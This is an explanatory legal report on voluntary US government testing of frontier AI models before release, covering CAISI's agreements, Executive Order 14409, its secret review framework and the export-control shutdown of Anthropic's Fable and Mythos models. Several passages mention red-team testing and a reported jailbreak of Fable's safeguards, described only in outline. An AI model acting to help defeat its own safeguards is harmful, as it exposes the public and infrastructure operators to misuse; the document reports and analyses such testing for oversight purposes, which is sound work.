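# The legal status of voluntary government testing of AI models before release

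## What government testing before release involves

In pre-release testing, the government evaluates an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. A small office in the US Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has done this work since 2024. It tests frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level available, under agreements that developers may decline to sign. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a larger review process on the same terms, and he described it as voluntary too. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models that Anthropic had already released. Whether the testing is still legally voluntary depends first on what the testers do and what the developers have agreed to.

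### What the developer hands over and what comes back

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the office. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also put filters around them, which limits what a tester can learn. A tester who asks such a model for help breaking into a power company and gets a refusal learns that the refusal works, but not what the model could do for someone who found a way past it.

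NIST has disclosed little about how the testing works. "Access" could mean a private connection to a model on the developer's own machines, or a copy of the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its architecture make up the working model. The 2026 agreements allow for testing in classified environments, which suggests that some models run on computers the government has cleared for secrets. Where the weights are kept is important to developers, because a rival or foreign intelligence service that stole them would have the product.

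The Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the institute found Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. Part of the work is research into testing methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with NIST on probing models for misuse and unexpected behavior, with shared datasets and procedures meant to make the tests reproducible.

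The government shares its findings with the developer. According to NIST, CAISI identified security issues in OpenAI and Anthropic systems, and both companies then published accounts of the improvements they made as a result. Other parts of the government also learn of the results. Evaluators from different agencies may join a test, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of interagency experts, gives regular feedback.

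The public gets the least. On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd objected in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) on June 26, citing the value of the office's public work on the security flaws of DeepSeek, a Chinese model family. The halt was either partial or short. The office's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on June 16. (Testing that one took nobody's consent, because its developer had posted the weights for anyone to download.)

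None of these results has had any automatic legal effect, either to make a release unlawful or to grant a permission the developer needed. NIST describes the purpose of the testing as "driving voluntary product improvements". Any further consequence requires a separate decision by an official with some other power. In an example from Ball and Frazier, CAISI concludes that a new model would expose critical infrastructure to attack. The head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would then have to judge that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently" before further powers became available. Those powers allow the government to give the defenders money and technical help, but not to hold back the model.

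### The agreements with CAISI

The practice dates from August 29, 2024, when the office was still the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Each set up a framework for the institute to access the company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

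President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in 2025, but the testing office continued under a new name, CAISI. MeriTalk, a trade publication, dates the renaming to June 3 of that year. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and kept the voluntary agreements. A week earlier, he had described a place where a company could have its model checked, adding "we're not going to regulate it". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* repeats the remark from Deadline. The Commerce Department has since renamed the office CAISSI, though it used the name CAISI when it announced the 2026 agreements.

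The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came on May 5, 2026. NIST also said then that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. It reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The number of pre-release tests could be much lower, because NIST gave that figure right after a sentence that also covers assessments after release and "other research."

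NIST has announced these agreements, but neither it nor the companies appear to have published the text. What is public amounts to the points above, plus a remark that the drafters left room for flexibility. Several things a lawyer would want to know are missing:

- how long before a release the developer has to provide access;
- whether it must wait for the results;
- what the government may keep afterwards;
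- how either side gets out.

A developer can probably withdraw from testing, since no statute obliges it to stay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) called the original memoranda of understanding "non-legally binding agreements", as such memoranda usually are, and NIST still describes the office's agreements with developers as voluntary. But NIST calls the 2026 documents agreements rather than memoranda, so the older description may not apply to them. They could require notice before withdrawal or impose confidentiality duties that continue afterward.

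CAISI could do little to stop a developer from withdrawing. NIST is a standards agency, not a regulator, and when the May agreements came out, Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI lacked permanent legal standing because Congress had passed none of the bills that would give it a basis in statute. That also leaves it exposed to pressure from whichever administration is in power. White House officials worried about Collin Burns's ties to Anthropic, where he had worked as a researcher, and he lost the post of CAISI director after four days. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

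### Tests, reports and licenses

Arguments about "vetting" or "mandatory testing" often run together four arrangements that put quite different burdens on a developer.

- In a voluntary test, the developer chooses to let the government examine its model. A developer that refuses breaks no law and may release the model anyway. CAISI's agreements belong here.
- Under a duty to report, the developer has to tell the government something, for example that it is training a very large model, or what its own safety tests found. Officials need never touch the model.
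- Under a duty to be tested, the developer has to let officials examine the model, but it may release the model afterwards whatever they find, unless some other law stands in the way. Mine owners are in this position toward federal safety inspectors, whom they have to admit.
- Under a license, release is unlawful until an official permits it. Lawyers also call this preclearance. New drugs work this way: a manufacturer may not sell one until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

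Even specialists sometimes confuse reporting test results with submitting a model for government testing. Ball and Frazier write that President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on supplies for national defense, to "require AI model testing" in 2023. His order required developers to submit reports, including the results of their own red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It did not require anyone to submit a model to government testers. The difference matters a good deal in court. Ball and Frazier accept that the statute lets the government gather information from companies, but they find that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly" into any of its provisions.

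A testing arrangement can also change in practice while its label stays the same. If a developer must submit to a test and wait for it to finish, and the government may take as long as it likes, the developer effectively needs permission to release the model. A voluntary test can become "de facto mandatory", meaning that the law allows companies to refuse but the consequences are so serious that none would seriously consider it. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, expects federal buying to push the new review process in this direction, without any statute or regulation that mentions a license.

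### Executive orders, procurement and the First Amendment

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can tell agencies what to study, whom to consult and how to use powers they already have. It cannot create a new power over private companies, which must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The Supreme Court for that reason struck down President Truman's 1952 order seizing the country's steel mills (*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*). When a president calls a program voluntary in an executive order, he may therefore be making a concession or only describing the limits of his authority. Ball and Frazier, writing a month before the June order, thought it unlikely that the president could force developers into a review. Executive orders are also easy to undo, as happened with the 2023 order on AI.

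In procurement, the process by which the government buys things, an agency publishes a description of what it wants, scores the offers, and signs a contract with the winner on terms the agency has largely written itself. A seller can refuse those terms, so they are not legally commands. But Tillipman argues that the government, unlike an ordinary customer, is also "the rule writer, and the gatekeeper to federal business", and that the large AI developers already sell to it and want to sell more. A term in a federal contract can therefore change their behavior as surely as a regulation would.

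The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. It binds federal, state and local officials but not private companies, as the Supreme Court restated in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep its Mythos Preview model from the general public therefore raised no First Amendment question. An official's order to do the same might have raised one, if releasing a model counts as speech. A government act that stops speech before it takes place, rather than punishing it afterwards, is a prior restraint, and courts treat it with particular suspicion. Less direct pressure can raise the same problem, such as an official's threat meant to make a company hold something back "voluntarily", or an unconstitutional condition, which requires someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit such as a contract.

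### The main events of 2026

The dates from April to the end of June come mainly from Forrest's *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (2026) and a U.S. Senate letter (2026) that five senators sent to the administration in August.

- April 7: Anthropic makes its first public statements about Claude Mythos Preview, and about a week later says it will withhold the model from general release.
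- May 5: CAISI announces its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June 5: The White House issues National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in national security work.
- June 9: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected organizations.
- June 12: The Commerce Department directs Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic turns them off for everyone.
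- June 26: Mythos 5 returns for a set of trusted partners, and OpenAI limits access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration.
- June 30: The Commerce Department lifts its controls on Anthropic's two models.
- Around August 1: The administration finalizes the framework for reviews under the June order, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports.
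- August 3: The five senators ask which legal powers the administration means to use to restrict AI models.
- September 10: The framework is still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- September 29: Six companies sign a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe.
- October 11: The Telegraph reports that the administration has dropped its request that developers not share unreleased models with Britain's institute, a story carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).
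- December 3: The White House publishes deadlines under the accord, including December 31 for hiring an outside auditor; the pledges stay voluntary, writes Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

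## What the June 2026 executive order asks of developers

Executive Order 14409 directs federal officials and places no duty on AI developers. Section 3, which covers frontier models, gives the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review process that developers may choose to use. The secretary of war acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, is named only as one of the parties the three secretaries must consult. The process therefore centers on intelligence and cybersecurity agencies rather than CAISI, which already had testing agreements with developers.

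### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3(a) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says agencies must build a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of standard tests for comparing models. The tests cover only a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition, although chemical weapons are among the risks that CAISI looks for. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not find out how close its model came to the threshold.

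The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must first consult the national cyber director and several others. The law firm Pillsbury reads the phrase as covering both setting the threshold and making decisions about individual models. That is the more natural reading, because the order names nobody else to make those decisions. A strict reading, however, could limit the phrase to setting the threshold.

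Section 3(b) contains the part that developers would actually use. The agencies must design a "voluntary framework" together with AI developers, and through it a developer would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure;
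- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organizations that get to use the model early.

Most of those rules protect the developer, which is lending out its most valuable product. Insider risk is the danger that somebody with authorized access copies or leaks the model. The partner stage is supposed to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that could use covered models to defend themselves, so the partners need not all be large companies.

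In Section 3(c), the president adds that nothing "in this section" authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as authority to license models, but the clause does not forbid licensing under another law, and Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing authority. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order omits the words "in this section", which makes the disclaimer look broader than it is. A company would have trouble holding the government to the disclaimer, since Section 5(c) provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

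### The 30-day period

Under the executive order, the government gets access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Public release comes after that. Much of the press instead described the 30 days as a review before public release, as Forlini (2026) did in Fortune in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A client note from the law firm King & Spalding, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, also describes the period as ending at public release.

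Suppose a developer wants its partners to have a model on October 1. It could give the government access from September 1. The order has no rule about when the public gets the model, so public release could come a week after the partners get it or a year after. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* gives the fullest account of this sequence and raises the possibility that a model is never released beyond the partners.

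A developer deciding whether to take part cannot tell from the order's wording how long its public release would be delayed. The delay would be a month at most if the review ended in public release, but a partner stage comes first. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules. They would have to allow for the partner stage too.

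The wording is lenient toward developers in other ways. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that gave the government three days would still meet the order's terms. The period is counted back from the developer's planned release to partners, and nothing requires the developer to postpone that release if the testers have not finished. The order does not address developers that release a model to the public without releasing it to partners first, perhaps because the drafters assumed that no developer of a covered model would do this.

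### What the text leaves open

A developer can ask whether its model is covered, but Section 3(a) does not require the NSA director to wait for a request before designating a model. Designating one unasked before release would be difficult, because the NSA could not test the model unless it got access through CAISI's agreements. After release, it could test the model much as any other customer could. A designation alone would not oblige the developer to do anything, but customers, and any agency that does have power to act, would learn from it that the NSA considers the model unusually capable of attacks.

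The order does not define a trusted partner, set criteria for choosing one or provide a rule for disagreements between the developer and the government. The law firm A&O Shearman noticed the missing criteria and urged companies to approach the agencies early. Just Security took this advice as a sign of patronage. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly clear the Republican National Committee for early access before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee.

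A freedom-of-information lawsuit has produced some evidence of how trusted partners are selected. The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list. Twenty-eight of the records, dated June 25 to September 17, are messages to AI labs, nearly all emails, that identify trusted partners cleared for access to a covered model before its release. The government said it withheld them because the names derive from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. It seems, then, that a lab submits a list of customers and officials reply with the names they accept. That is closer to clearance than to joint selection, although the government's list does not show whether officials ever rejected a customer. The practice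 began about five weeks before the framework was complete.

The largest gap in the signed order is that it postpones the question of what happens after a bad test result. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on May 20, citing sources familiar with the draft, that it would do so. As with CAISI's tests, a bad result has no automatic legal effect, so the developer may fix the model, hold it back or release it anyway. Section 3 also gives the developer no procedure for contesting the result.

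### The May draft and the cancelled signing

President Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) uses a leaked copy of that draft. The draft had the same title, a very similar review process and the same disclaimer of licensing, word for word. The main difference was that it allowed the government up to 90 days of access. That period also ended with release to other trusted partners, according to the wording quoted in PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order*. The Washington Times (2026) correctly described it at the time as a preview "ahead of release to partners, let alone the general public". Some companies had wanted a much shorter period, such as 14 days, according to a news report carried by The Portland Medium.

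The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing and slow American companies down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of its sources explained the cancellation by saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

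Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft about as mild as a serious response to the risk could be. They granted that a lab that took part would release its model later than one that did not, and that it was unclear whether CAISI could keep up. (Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that developers released six models in a recent three-month stretch.) But they argued that if the government dropped the order, it would still get access through back channels, on terms that varied by case.

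Work on the text continued. The records withheld in the lawsuit include a seven-page draft dated May 24, in which the national cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department's advisers on the president's powers, discuss legal authorities. Trump signed the order on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two versions and places the notable changes in Section 3, where 90 days became 30. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) treats the shorter period as a concession that left the core design unchanged, including the classified review. The president had therefore at least partly met the complaint about delay, but he had done little about the fear of de facto licensing, since the disclaimer was already in the draft that Sacks objected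 to.

### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the framework on time. The list of withheld records includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete, and Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, White House staff went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. After that meeting, Forlini found it unclear whether the text was final, but the document's date supports the official's account.

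What is known of the contents comes mostly from unnamed people familiar with that meeting. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report, has the most detail:

- The framework applies to closed, proprietary US models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks.
- It exempts US open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.
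- It will probably bring in Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Meta might not have to take part.
- Its definition of "state-of-the-art" is general enough that a developer and the White House could disagree about whether a model qualifies.

The Journal wrote that companies in the first group "would have to voluntarily submit" their models, and the conflict between "have to" and "voluntarily" illustrates the difficulty with the program.

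Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption for open models. In a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, two people with knowledge of the meeting describe the exemption as the government's position for now, so it may not last. The executive order itself does not distinguish between open and closed models, so officials must have added the exemption when they wrote the framework. The exemption is odd from a security point of view, because a developer can switch off a closed model if something goes wrong, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot recall weights that people have already copied. On the other side, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang has argued that open models strengthen cybersecurity and spread innovation. Huang had met Trump and Commerce Secretary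 Lutnick the week before the meeting.

The administration decided to show the framework's text only to companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it does not require the framework to be published. Many people outside government had expected to read it. An official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

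On September 9, 28 organizations asked the president to release the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signers ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some portions might have to stay secret, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details released. Their strongest practical argument was that if only the largest companies know the rules, the rules may end up favoring those companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. The signers also wanted Congress to have the text while it worked on its own legislation.

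The letter did not succeed. In mid-September the government released 132 pages in response to the information request. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as "very partly" revealed. On October 30 the government refused to release the framework itself, citing national security among other grounds. The national security exemption it used covers only properly classified material. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the government classified the document later or the remark was about something else. No published text, leaked copy or announced revision had appeared by early December.

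### "Voluntary" and its critics

The White House presents the voluntary design as a matter of principle. Its fact sheet contrasts the order with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach" and describes the government as a partner to companies that already lead the world. In a social media post that King & Spalding quotes, the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models at all, saying "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

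Several readers thought the order nonetheless prepared the way for a mandatory system. To license models by how dangerous they are, a government needs a way to measure the danger, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that Section 3(a) supplies one. On this view, a later president or Congress could use the benchmark as the basis for a mandatory system. This fairly describes what the agencies must build, but it also predicts how others might use it, and the same tests would be just as useful to a program that stayed voluntary.

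Other critics believe licensing has already arrived. By June 26, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, had called the order a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime. Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. It concedes that "no single step creates a licensing regime" and bases its argument on the whole sequence of events. It cites the export controls on Anthropic's models and notes that OpenAI said publicly that it limited GPT-5.6 because of the government's request. It adds that in July, according to Axios, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging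 Technology, told Yicai that a company would have no real room to refuse once the White House had decided its model was a security risk.

These are serious points, but they mostly concern what officials did, not what the order authorizes. The framework did not exist when Anthropic took its models down or when OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, and the Commerce Department relied on export controls, not on Section 3. Under the text of the order alone, a developer may decline, as the White House says.

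According to Just Security's essay, the order is labeled voluntary because it cites no statute that could support licensing. The essay predicts that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt to require licenses without one.

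## What legal power the government has to require testing or stop a release

Executive Order 14409 cites no statute that lets an official compel an AI developer to do anything, so the government would need some other law to require testing or stop a release. The main candidates are the Defense Production Act, export control law and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The government has used export control law to take a model off the market, but its legal argument has serious gaps.

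### The steel mills case

President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. He relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief rather than on a statute. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, and Justice Hugo Black found no basis for the order in either an act of Congress or the Constitution.

Courts since then have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a president's power depends on what Congress has done. That power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act, weakest when the act goes against Congress's wishes, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with labor disputes. Congress had also considered a seizure power in 1947 and left it out of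 the law.

If President Trump ordered developers to submit their models for testing, his lawyers would probably argue that Congress has been silent on the question. Congress has debated several AI bills without passing them, which is weaker evidence of its wishes than its 1947 decision not to let presidents seize plants in labor disputes. But even if Congress has been silent, the president would still need to find the power in the Constitution. In 1952, the Supreme Court held that Truman's command of the armed forces did not allow him to seize steel mills, even though the Korean War depended on steel.

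### The Defense Production Act

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to impose a reporting duty on developers of models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in total. These developers had to report their red-team results, their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected from theft.

Section 705 is the part of the act that supports such a duty. It lets the government collect information it needs to carry out the act, for example by asking manufacturers whether they could supply the armed forces in a crisis. The Commerce Department relied on Section 705 in September 2024 when it proposed a rule requiring quarterly AI reports, but it never finalized the rule.

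Section 705 lets the government require developers to report information, but it does not let the government block a release. Anyone who willfully ignores a Section 705 demand risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A developer that answered fully could still release the model the next day without breaking the act, even if the test results it reported were alarming.

Section 101 of the act is more forceful, but it was written for purchases. It allows the president to make a company accept certain defense orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The government might try to use a priority order to get access to an unreleased model. But Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and most developers do not sell unreleased models with the safeguards removed. A developer that already lends such models to CAISI would have weaker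 grounds for refusing. Even if the order succeeded, it would let the government test the model but not delay its release.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The June 2026 order did not bring it back.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026, after extensive voluntary testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations for thousands of hours in total to look for ways around the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic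 had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials about its report of getting past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, the government called at 1 p.m. to say the company had 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", but gave no further details. The models were still online when the deadline passed at 2:30. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received the June 12 directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

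The two sides disagreed about how bad the jailbreak was. David Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor vulnerabilities.

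Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was very inconsistent with the report's contents. Her view deserves some weight because she had seen the evidence, though Anthropic chose who could see it. The government has not published its own assessment.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg story. The letter did not forbid Anthropic to offer the models to Americans at home, but the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality at a few hours' notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. For a consumer product with a very large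 number of users, the letter therefore had the effect of a recall, though a developer that had verified every customer's citizenship or residence status might have kept a domestic service running.

The government then relaxed the restrictions in stages. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed selected trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* dates the end of the directive to June 30. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide by the next day.

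On the day of the shutdown, an administration official had given a different kind of condition for restoring access. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports the official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. In another account, an official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. Neither condition appears in Executive Order 14409.

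### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning items with both civilian and military uses. BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can act faster by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license for a certain transaction. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, without advance notice or public comment.

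BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they typically concern dealings with particular counterparties and that a public rule often follows. The Anthropic letter instead covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, and applied to a product that had never been subject to export controls.

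Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

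Section 744.22 applies to specific countries, which makes it a poor match for a worldwide ban. BIS could reasonably worry about Chinese military intelligence using a model that is good at hacking, and Mayer Brown accepts that the reported capabilities give this worry a factual basis. But a worldwide ban also covers ordinary users elsewhere, such as an accountant in Canada. The government could reply that foreign agents hide behind innocent customers in friendly countries. That is true of many exports, but BIS had never before used that risk to require a license for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

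Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said Section 4817 requires before an agency treats something as an emerging technology. In the letter, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding and whether rival models had the same capability.

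Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). He said none was required, because "is informed" letters do not need the formal sign-off that license applications get from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His testimony explains how BIS normally handles such letters but leaves open whether Section 4817 requires something more when the technology is new.

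Kessler also said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the office that does such assessments. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the 90-minute deadline. If CAISI assessed the jailbreak, it either worked very fast or relied heavily on what it had learned in earlier testing. The second possibility should interest other developers, because the results of a voluntary test would then have helped support a compulsory order.

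### Whether answering a prompt is an export

An export license requirement applies only if something is exported. Suppose a Canadian paralegal in Toronto asks Fable to summarize a contract. Her question goes to a computer that runs the model for Anthropic, and the model's answer is sent back to her screen. The Commerce Department has to show that Anthropic exported the model at some point in this exchange.

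It must begin by showing that the model is the kind of thing the regulations cover. They define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Model weights fit best, since they are information and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But the letter covered the models themselves, and Mayer Brown believe this was the first time the department had treated a whole AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter did not identify the other items that Fable and Mythos were supposed to be necessary for. (The regulatory definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.)

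In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced models on the list of controlled items. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. The rule would have helped the department in June 2026, when it had no published control on AI models to rely on.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that even if the model is covered, people who use it over the internet never receive the weights, which stay on the developer's servers. A control on the weights alone would therefore miss ordinary users and apply mainly to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department's legal case was strongest for those employees, but its second letter exempted them from the Mythos control two weeks later.

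The position is similar if the paralegal is visiting Chicago. Export law has a rule for foreigners inside the United States, called the deemed export rule. Under Section 734.13(b), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer who shows a secret chip design to a Chinese colleague in California may need an export license for China. Whether the rule applies depends on what counts as a "release".

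Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several reasons to think that a chat with a model is not a release:

- **The 2016 rule.** Under a regulation that BIS issued in 2016, a quick look at an item does not always count as a release. The mere chance to look does not count either, since someone who never took it has learned nothing about the technology. A Fable user sees answers, and does not see the weights, the architecture or the source code.
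- **Object code.** Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which it can run. The deemed export rule covers source code and leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from one to the other. A Fable user gets less than someone with object code, who at least has a copy of the program.
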